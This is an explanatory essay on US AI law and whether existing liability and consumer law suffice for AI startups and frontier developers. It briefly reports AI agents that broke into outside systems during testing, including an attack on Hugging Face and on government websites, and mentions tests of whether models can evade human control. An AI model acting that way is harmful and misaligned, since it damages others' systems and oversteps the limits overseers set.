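# Are existing laws enough for AI startups and foundation-model developers?

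## What counts as an AI startup, a frontier developer and existing law

A company that trains an AI model, or adapts one that another company trained, has to obey the same laws as any other business. Consumer protection agencies can act against it if it deceives its customers, people it injures can sue it for negligence, and it has to follow copyright and privacy law. American legislators, investors and researchers disagree over whether these laws are enough, or whether companies that build the most powerful models should have additional duties. A rule that costs a large company almost nothing to follow may be a serious expense for a firm of ten people, but a firm that small may also be unable to pay for the harm its model does.

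In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over cybersecurity incidents. According to the California Attorney General's Office in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. An attorney general could accuse any business of misleading the public. It is harder to say whether a company must have particular safeguards in place while it is still testing a model, and this is roughly where people who trust existing law disagree with people who want more. Much of the dispute concerns companies that, unlike OpenAI, are neither large nor well known to regulators.

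### Models, developers and four kinds of "startup"

A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that other companies can adapt to many tasks. The same model may power both a law firm's document search and a schoolchild's tutoring app. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models of the day. Most US statutes and bills instead define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

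That number measures training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Several accounts of the laws mistakenly describe it as a speed, in operations per second. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need roughly 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. Legislators use training compute as a proxy for capability because more of it has usually meant a more capable model, but the proxy is loose. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

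A developer is a company that trains a model, and a deployer is a company that uses it in a product or a decision. A bank that screens loan applicants with a licensed model is a deployer. OpenAI is both, since it trains models and runs ChatGPT on them.

"Startup" is the slipperiest word in the debate. It covers at least four kinds of company, and their legal positions have little in common:

- A company may build an application on somebody else's model. It sends its users' requests to a large developer's model over the internet and pays by use. It trains nothing, so it is purely a deployer, and the law it meets depends on whether the application sorts job applicants or suggests recipes.
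- Another company fine-tunes a downloadable model: it takes a model that anyone can download and trains it a little further on its own data. The extra computing is usually tiny beside the original run, but it can change how the model behaves. A statute has to settle whether this company counts as a developer, and of what.
- A third trains a modest model of its own from scratch, perhaps for speech in one language or for reading medical scans. It is a developer in the full sense and sits far below 10^26 operations.
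- A pre-revenue laboratory spends heavily on training models but has few or no sales. It may have billions of dollars from investors. By age and income it is a startup, and by computing power it may be a frontier developer.

When an investor warns that a bill will crush startups and its sponsor replies that the bill exempts them, the two may well be talking about different items on that list.

### General law, special regimes and what triggers a rule

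General law is law that binds businesses whether or not they use AI, such as negligence, consumer protection and copyright. A special regime is a statute that imposes duties on developers because they build certain AI models. Some AI statutes are neither. In May 2026 Colorado required companies that deploy AI in areas such as employment, education, housing and banking to tell people when it influences a decision about them, as Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*. This law is not general law, because it applies only to companies that use AI. It is not a special regime either, because the duty depends on how a company uses a model, regardless of the model's size.

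Colorado's law is an example of use-based regulation. Model-based regulation starts from a property of the model. The best-known attempt is California's SB 1047 of 2024, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Entity-based regulation starts from a property of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this approach and suggest a company's total annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger.

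Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules, which supporters say leave developers free to experiment, still burden developers indirectly, because customers who face heavy compliance costs adopt less AI. They also argue that model-based rules go out of date as training methods change and do not address company-wide risks, such as an insider who sabotages a developer's safety systems. They do not claim that one trigger is sufficient, and their proposal excludes narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims. A trigger set at a high level of spending would exclude nearly all startups, but it would cover a pre-revenue laboratory that spends billions, which a trigger based on sales would miss.

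### Four tests of "enough"

People who disagree about whether existing law is enough are often answering different questions. One is whether the law covers the conduct. It clearly covers a good deal of misuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan note, for example, that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal. For the rest, Bommasani and colleagues recommend assessing marginal risk, the danger that foundation models add to what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The law that dealt with the older danger will probably cover a model that adds little to it, but there may be a gap if the model adds a lot. They suggest that reviewing regulators' existing powers would help find such gaps.

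A law can cover the conduct and still be impossible to enforce. The victim may be unable to show which model did the harm, or the company responsible may have no money. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it might owe, and such a company has less reason to take care. Those damages could be very large. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's current frontier law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A pre-revenue laboratory that caused such a loss might have only its investors' unspent money to pay the damages.

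Bonta sued OpenAI after the incidents had happened, and most lawsuits likewise follow an injury. Defenders of existing law can answer that fear of a lawsuit changes behaviour in advance, which is true of companies that expect to be caught and to pay. Special rules can apply earlier, but governments must then write them with less knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues take the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report: governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless measures, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

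The fourth test is whether the law gives government the information it needs. Negligence law doesn't require anyone to report a near miss. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's frontier law as largely an attempt to fill that gap. In its account, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, government bodies get powers to check what companies say, and legislators use the results to decide what to do next. Someone who thinks negligence and consumer law already deter bad conduct could accept such a law without contradiction, while someone who wants strict safety rules could think it far too weak.

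### SB 1047 and the veto

The American dispute took its present shape in 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe two main parts of the final version. The first would have required developers of frontier models to submit plans for testing for and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that involved mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The second would have required them to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the attorney general could have sought damages for harms that resulted from a breach. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the bill created this duty of care or only wrote down an existing one in more concrete form.

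Other provisions went well beyond negligence law. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down models under their direct control. It also placed obligations on companies that supply computing power and on auditors, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS counts the shutdown requirement among the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the later bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has such a requirement.

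Much of Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that perhaps the most common criticism of its trigger was that it would catch more companies over time. As computing gets cheaper, a small company might be able to afford a training run that only a giant could afford in 2024, but the 10^26 threshold would stay the same. An amendment therefore also required the computing for the training run to cost at least $100 million. If the price of computing halved, a run that once cost $120 million would cost $60 million and fall outside the bill, although the model would be just as capable. Companies that modified someone else's covered model came under the bill only if they spent $10 million or more on it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

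Wiener maintained that these figures would exempt most smaller startups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). He was largely right about three of the four kinds of company. An application builder trains nothing, a typical fine-tuner spends far less than $10 million, and a modest model meets neither condition. A pre-revenue laboratory could still have been covered, because neither condition depended on sales. The bill could also have affected exempt companies indirectly, because if a large developer had shut down a model, every application built on it would have stopped working.

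Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. One of his main complaints was the opposite of the startups'. He wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes this objection at length. A law that fully followed his reasoning would regulate more small companies than SB 1047 would have.

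Wiener responded in a statement from his office that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Taken literally, that is wrong, because general law applied to these companies both before and after the veto. They were not subject to a special regime, however, and much of the later debate is about how much that difference matters.

### Where US law stands in December 2026

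After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. Wiener then carried a second bill, SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and based on transparency. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

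New York and Illinois have followed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the compliance website AI Law Tracker gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law in July 2026. He said he signed it because Congress and the president had been unwilling to act (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois law also requires developers to hire an independent auditor.

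According to CSIS, the most burdensome proposals failed, and the ones that became law stay close to what large developers already do. That helps explain why these laws have some unexpected supporters. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Because the state laws mostly require large companies to write down and publish their existing practices, they provide little evidence of how a stricter law would affect startups.

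Congress has passed no frontier statute. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. President Trump then tried another route, and on December 11, 2025 he signed an executive order against state AI laws. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, go through its instructions:

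- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state laws and restrict some federal broadband money for states that have them. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models.
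- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, must explain how the existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to what AI models produce, and consider whether that ban overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers must draft a bill for pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The draft must leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on most questions about data centres and on the state's own use of AI.

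An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so its force depends on lawsuits, grant conditions and whatever Congress later enacts. Oddly, the instruction to the FTC would use general law to override AI-specific law. Levy reported that by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, and that states had introduced more AI bills than in the year before. Pressure did work in Utah, where a bill modelled on the New York and California laws stalled after the White House sent lawmakers a one-sentence memo opposing it.

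The administration has since shown some concern about frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without help, and officials briefly considered requiring government review before release. The June order only asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, and companies may refuse, as Cameron (2026) describes in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

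That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would create a federal framework and displace state laws on AI model development for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced the draft. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a separate safety bill but had no agreement by late September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election.

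Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market, while states should police harmful uses within their borders. They argue that inaction by Congress does not entitle states to pass sweeping AI laws. They think many state bills impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh the local benefit.

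After the election, Democrats are set to control both chambers when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that a federal standard could follow but that the patchwork of state laws would remain. Trump can still veto bills, so Londono (2026) concludes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that only a light-touch bill can become law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California legislators introduced two bills in early December that go much further than SB 53. One would let a state agency suspend the training, use or release of a model, and the other would let it cap the computing power that developers devote to frontier research.

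## The case for governing AI startups by existing law

One of California's December bills would let a state agency suspend a model's training. Many investors and free-market lawyers reject the assumption behind it, that government should supervise how companies build AI. They want government to punish people who do harm with AI and to leave developers free to build it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has campaigned hard for this view, and several think tanks and the startup association Engine hold versions of it.

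Some proponents want Congress to block state AI laws for a time, while a16z now wants Congress to pass a modest law of its own, but their reasoning is much the same. They argue that the law already applies to AI and that most of the harm people do with it is of a familiar kind, so new rules should wait until someone has shown a new danger. They also argue that rules on development cost small firms a lot and protect nobody directly, and that regulators do not yet know enough to write good ones.

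### The law has no exception for AI

"There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," Rohit Chopra said in 2023, when he ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that polices lenders. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes him with approval. Chopra was an unusually active regulator, so supporters of regulation can accept the premise too. Cato also points to everyday cases in which existing rules were applied to AI. The body that oversees American brokerage firms issued a notice on AI that created no new duties and referred firms to existing rules. When lawyers filed briefs containing errors or citations that an AI system had invented, courts punished them for ordinary professional misconduct.

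Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, opposes laws that attach extra liability to a decision because AI helped to make it. He argues that a man turned down for a job because of his race suffers the same harm whether a prejudiced manager, a broken spreadsheet or a bad algorithm caused the rejection. If AI exposes a kind of decision where the law protects people poorly, he blames the law rather than AI. He prefers Utah's approach, under which a business cannot defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming its AI. The Utah statute does contain a rule specific to AI, which requires businesses to tell consumers when they use generative AI to deal with them.

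The claim that most AI harms are familiar wrongs goes further than the claim that the law has no exception for AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* says that supposedly new harms consistently turn out to be traditional legal problems with a technological twist. Fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and negligence and product liability law already cover a system that injures someone. This generalises from the harms seen so far, and it is much more convincing for a biased hiring tool than for a model that could help somebody make a weapon. The Center partly concedes this, saying that truly new problems on the scale of existential risk belong with Congress. Its argument is thus mainly against state AI laws, and someone could accept nearly all of it and still want a federal statute on catastrophic risk.

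Existing law can also be burdensome. Cato warns that old rules can fit AI badly and that agencies can stretch them too far. It mentions that the Department of Transportation has considered changing its rules to accommodate driverless vehicles. Cato proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator temporarily lifts certain requirements for participating firms. Courts could stretch general law too. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a judge granted such an order under general law, the precedent would control how a company builds its models, with no coverage threshold to exempt small firms.

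### Hammers, protocols and aircraft

The best-known version of the argument is historical. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for a16z in January of that year, says that American law has long regulated how people use a technology, not how they build it. If someone attacks a neighbour with a hammer, prosecutors charge the attacker, and legislators do not regulate hammer-making separately. Perault says that Congress likewise put no burdens on TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data, or on the protocols behind websites and email. Developers could build what they liked with these protocols, but were legally responsible if their products broke the law.

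This comparison works well for many AI products. When a swindler uses a chatbot to write letters to pensioners, the police need to catch the swindler, and a rule about how many operations went into training the chatbot would not help them much. But the history is selective, because it leaves out products that need approval before they are sold or used. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it on evidence that it is safe and effective. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner's design before airlines may carry passengers in it, and also oversees production. Even a hammer manufacturer can owe damages if a badly designed head flies off and hits someone.

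A hammer usually injures one person at a time, and its buyer can see what it is. An airline passenger cannot inspect a wing, and damages paid after a crash do not bring anybody back. Society treats hammers and airliners differently for these reasons, which have little to do with whether a rule concerns "use" or "development". Some AI models are closer to the hammer, though Anthropic's Mythos is harder to place in that group. A small model that transcribes speech in one language, for example, can do only limited damage, and its mistakes are easy to see.

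Defenders of existing law can reasonably reply that Congress first required proof of safety for new drugs in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about a hundred people. Congress was responding to an obvious danger, and drug regulators today can rely on clinical trials, which measure something doctors agree about. AI has no equally settled test of safety. But this reply moves away from the comparison with hammers, because it accepts that government may regulate how a product is made once the danger is plain and a good test exists.

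The internet comparison is also weak, because TCP/IP is a published set of rules that nobody operates. A developer that offers a model over the internet runs it on computers it controls and can change it or switch it off. Some AI systems also act without anyone misusing them. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Lau and colleagues report that companies later disclosed other cases in which agents broke into outside systems, including government websites, during testing. In a test there is no dishonest customer to prosecute. Perault could answer that the developer was itself the user and that hacking and negligence law apply to it. That seems right, but a court would then have to judge development, by deciding whether the company had tested its models carefully enough.

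### What rules on development cost a small firm

Perault also argues that a startup cannot assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated statute, as a large company may be able to. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, add that some startups have no lawyer. Engine Advocacy (2023) said in comments to the Department of Commerce that the average startup at the earliest funding stage has only about $55,000 a month to run on. If a statute required a $200,000 audit, that startup would spend more than three and a half months' budget on it, while the expense would be negligible for a company the size of Google.

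A month after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that a government agency license AI companies, Engine warned that a mandatory licence could become a "regulatory moat" that protects companies already in the market. It wanted rules to rise with risk, so that facial recognition software for fitting glasses would face fewer obligations than software used by police. It also preferred voluntary audits and suggested a safe harbour, meaning some legal protection for firms that took part.

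These costs would matter less if the rules clearly protected people. Perault says they do not, at least directly, because a complex compliance regime for developers will not change whether a criminal is liable for using AI to commit fraud or to share intimate images without consent. He is correct about liability, but rules can also protect people indirectly by making harm less likely. A standard for car brakes, for example, saves pedestrians even though it does not change a drunk driver's guilt.

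A high coverage threshold also greatly weakens the cost argument, because a firm outside the statute has no audit to pay for. Recent objections have therefore shifted to the threshold itself. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that counted models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of the figure in most US statutes and bills. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Anyone who objects on these grounds accepts that special rules may suit a few companies and disputes which ones.

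### Waiting for evidence

Legislators who agree that some AI models might be dangerous still have to decide what to require, and the International Center for Law & Economics doubts that anyone can do this well yet. It describes AI as a large collection of different computing methods, so a rule for "AI" will either stifle harmless uses or miss new ones. Engine Advocacy makes the same point by citing three federal bills from 2017 and 2018 that each defined AI differently. The objection is fair against broad AI laws but weaker against a statute that applies only to the largest training runs, although legislators still have to decide what the developers behind those runs must do.

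The Center recommends waiting and cites commercial spaceflight as a precedent. In 2004 Congress restricted new safety regulation of private spaceflight companies for a "learning period", which the Center credits for the industry's growth. But the restriction covered only the safety of the people on board, who had agreed to take the risk, and the government went on licensing launches to protect everyone on the ground. An adult who signs up for an experimental AI service is in roughly the same position as a passenger. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack never agreed to that risk, so the 2004 law is not a precedent for leaving it unprotected.

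Some defenders of existing law also propose changes. Perault wants technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office test whether models can evade human control and what they can do in areas such as chemical and biological attacks. It also proposes that new law target marginal risk, the added danger that Bommasani and colleagues also recommend measuring. Such an office would strengthen the case for waiting, because the government would be learning in the meantime. The roadmap does not say whether developers would have to hand over their models for testing, and without access the office might learn little.

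a16z is less careful about cyberattacks. It accepts that AI lets people with minimal technical skill attack critical infrastructure, but says that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because defenders gain from it too. Even if both sides gained equally, the damage could grow. An attacker needs only one weak target, and a rural hospital may install the new defences two years after attackers have the new tools. Whether the risk grows depends on how fast each side adopts the technology, and the roadmap includes no measurements of this.

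### How a16z came to accept a federal standard

a16z gave its campaign a name in July 2024, when its founders published a manifesto. "Little Tech" means startups, and Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, call bad government policies the greatest threat to them. The label is broader than it sounds. In the recommendations of March 2025, Ramaswamy and colleagues say that all of the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from startups. On that reading the category would seem to include OpenAI and Anthropic.

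Perault's title summed up the firm's message in January 2025. He criticised lawmakers who sort models by "the math that is used to create them", and said that enforcement could improve without new laws on development. He was open to new laws against harmful conduct if they addressed a risk supported by evidence and did more good than harm. Two months later Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the slogan about regulating harms but asked the federal government to lead in "promoting and regulating a national AI market". They also wanted it to clarify that existing copyright law protects developers' ability to train models. Courts were still considering that question, so they were asking the government to settle existing law in developers' favour.

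The later roadmap has no date on it, but it quotes the message with which Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of AI in October 2025, so a16z published it that month or afterwards. It calls on Congress to pass AI legislation, and one of its nine parts is a national transparency standard for "base models", in effect foundation models. Developers would have to disclose:

- who built the model
- when they released it, and what period its training data covers
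- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

This list resembles a food label, a comparison a16z itself makes. It would help a small business choose a model, but it would not include whether the developer had tested for dangerous capabilities, what the tests found or whether anything had gone wrong. A developer could comply in an afternoon, which is part of the appeal for a startup.

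The list still imposes a duty on companies because they develop models, which Perault had argued against. The roadmap also exempts "less powerful models", which Congress could apply only by measuring power. The usual proxy, training compute, is taken from the mathematics of training. By then the firm no longer objected to laws that sort models by size if they required very little.

In return, a16z wants federal control of model development. The roadmap divides the work between Congress and the states as Perault and Ramaswamy do, and adds that states should keep hearing injury claims. But if Congress took over regulating model development and adopted only those five disclosures, large developers would have to reveal much less about risk than California now requires. The trade has also become harder to get. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December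 2026 Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, none of which would displace stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models.

### The president's statement and the September accord

The existing-law view gained its most powerful supporter, President Trump, in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk had backed him. Trump replied on social media on September 14, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" (quoted in KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, 2026). Senators were then discussing whether to make developers prove that they take reasonable precautions. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, took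 Trump to mean that existing legal powers were adequate and that he would probably not sign a bill with new rules.

His evidence was that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News reports that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk and that officials had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. These actions show that the government has power over developers, but they have little in common with the law that Cato and Lyons defend, which applies the same rule to everyone and lets a company argue its case before a judge. A startup would find it harder to plan for an official with broad discretion to ban one company's model than for a statute. One of the December bills would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect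 formalise what the administration already does.

Two weeks after his posts, on September 29, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company xAI. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text is less than 400 words long and includes a request that companies ensure their AI does not hack other systems "in unintended ways" (AFP, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026). The main promises are that each company will adopt internal controls, have an outside auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the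 accord "morally binding", meaning that the law does not enforce it.

Each company has since agreed to hire its auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards are due a month later, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

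The accord costs small companies little or nothing, since none of them signed it. It resembles Engine's old proposal for voluntary audits, but without the safe harbour that was meant to give companies a reason to commission them. General law may supply a little of the missing enforcement, because a company that advertises an audit it never commissioned could face a claim for deceiving its customers. But a well-funded laboratory that did not sign the accord has made no commitment that anyone could sue it for breaking.

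The accord is awkward evidence for the existing-law position. If negligence and consumer protection law were enough, the White House would have had little need to ask for auditors and board committees. According to the accord's text, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. A defender of existing law could agree with him about liability and still prefer this experiment to new legislation, because companies can drop an audit that proves useless more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

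### Investors and their interests

Critics of a16z often start with its financial interests. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, argues that the firm's politics follow its investments, and that it wants government to leave AI alone because it owns stakes in AI startups. He counts nearly $50 million in political spending by July 2024, most of it through a group that represents the cryptocurrency industry. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) also questions the "Little Tech" label, because Marc Andreessen sits on the board of Meta.

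The firm answers that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so a boom in unsafe products followed by a crash would hurt its own investors. This is reasonable, but even a 20-year fund has no stake in losses that fall on people outside the market, and a catastrophe could cost the public far more than the fund invested.

A better answer is that an argument can be sound whoever makes it. Cato and Lyons reach similar conclusions by reasoning anyone can check, and whether a hammer is a poor analogy for a frontier model doesn't depend on a16z's investments. The suspicion also applies to the other side. Engine uses the term "regulatory moat" to charge that large companies ask for rules because rules keep out competitors. Trump takes the opposite view of the same companies, asking when an industry's leaders ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule cannot both protect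 OpenAI from its rivals and bankrupt it, so one has to look at what the rule would do.

A speaker's financial interest matters more when a claim rests on their word. When an investor says that a bill will ruin startups, listeners usually cannot check the accounts and have good reason to ask for independent evidence. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for the watchdog group The Midas Project, Johnston (2026) surveys 18 of the firm's investments and accuses many of the companies of knowingly breaking the rules or designing products to exploit gaps in consumer protection. If he is right about even a few of them, that bears on the argument as well as on the people making it, because it suggests that existing law did not deter those companies. The roadmap's remedy is to give enforcement agencies more money, staff and technical expertise. The firm spends tens of millions of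 dollars on politics and could use some of that money to support larger budgets for those agencies.

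## The case for strengthening liability law instead

The White House wants lawsuits to keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI is most likely to be safe when its creators "are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks think existing liability laws work better than new rules, according to The Next Web's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026).

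Several legal scholars favor using liability law but doubt that it works in its present form. According to The Next Web, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an AI agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for and leave nobody legally responsible. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish how careful companies have to be. Weil and others would still let developers choose their own precautions, as Perault would, but they would change the law so that a developer that chooses badly pays for the resulting harm.

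### How liability deters

Tort law lets people sue for injuries, usually by showing that someone failed to take reasonable care. A company that expects to be sued will compare the cost of a precaution with the damages it would avoid. If the damages equal the harm, the company has as much reason to prevent that harm as society does. The government doesn't need to know which precaution is best, because the choice is left to the company. Its engineers probably do know, and they can quickly change the precaution if the model changes.

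The duty of care already applies to everyone, so a legislature doesn't need to set a threshold for which developers are covered. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that courts can judge each case on its facts when technology changes faster than regulations, and that many courts are harder for an industry to capture than one agency. Tort law also gives companies a reason to do more than regulators require, because a court can find a company negligent even if it obeyed every regulation.

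Relying on liability law suits most startups, because a company's expected damages fall as its product gets safer, while an audit costs about the same whether the product is dangerous or harmless. A company whose app suggests recipes would have no forms to fill in and little risk of having to pay damages.

Liability law only works if somebody sues and wins. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal a woman's bank login. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Cases can take years, and most settle before a court issues a ruling that could guide other companies. Election interference may have no obvious plaintiff at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore want tort law to supplement regulation, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. They support stronger liability largely as a stopgap while the United States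 has so little regulation of frontier AI.

### Why liability deters small firms least

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm this year. The expected harm is $1 million. A $200,000 precaution that halves the chance would save society $500,000 in expected harm, so it is worth buying.

A developer with $10 billion in assets could pay the whole $1 billion in damages. If the law makes it pay for any harm it causes, the $200,000 precaution saves it $500,000 in expected damages, so it buys the precaution. A developer with $20 million in assets can lose only $20 million, however much harm it does. The precaution reduces its expected payment from $20,000 to $10,000, so it skips the precaution because the saving is far less than $200,000.

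With these numbers, and if victims always won, any company with less than $400 million would skip the precaution. If victims won only one case in three, the precaution would save even the $10 billion company only about $167,000, so that company would skip it too.

When a startup can do far more damage than it can pay for, liability alone therefore deters it less than it would deter a richer company. The same $20 million company could pay a $5 million claim, though, and most application builders will never cause a billion-dollar accident. A pre-revenue laboratory is more worrying because it may be training a powerful model with money it will have spent by the time anyone sues.

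Small companies can also do a lot of damage by repeating the same mistake many times. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) discusses AI tools that give legal advice. Early-stage companies with little money often run these tools and can cheaply serve thousands of people. If a tool repeated one error across all its users, the company's assets might cover only a tiny fraction of the losses. Many such companies also disclaim liability in their terms of service, and their customers are often people who could not afford a lawyer.

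Large developers can pay more in damages than small ones, but this protects the public only up to a point. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that damages cannot motivate a company to avoid harm larger than its own resources. No developer could pay for a harm of $10 trillion, for example.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. In a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argued that courts should also treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, but say that courts are reluctant to add new activities and usually decline to apply the rule to dangerous objects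 after a manufacturer has sold them.

The main attraction of strict liability is that no jury has to decide how much testing was enough. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent harms a third party. A developer that has taken all reasonable care and still expects to cause $50 million of harm a year pays nothing under negligence but pays the full $50 million under strict liability, which may lead it to delay the release.

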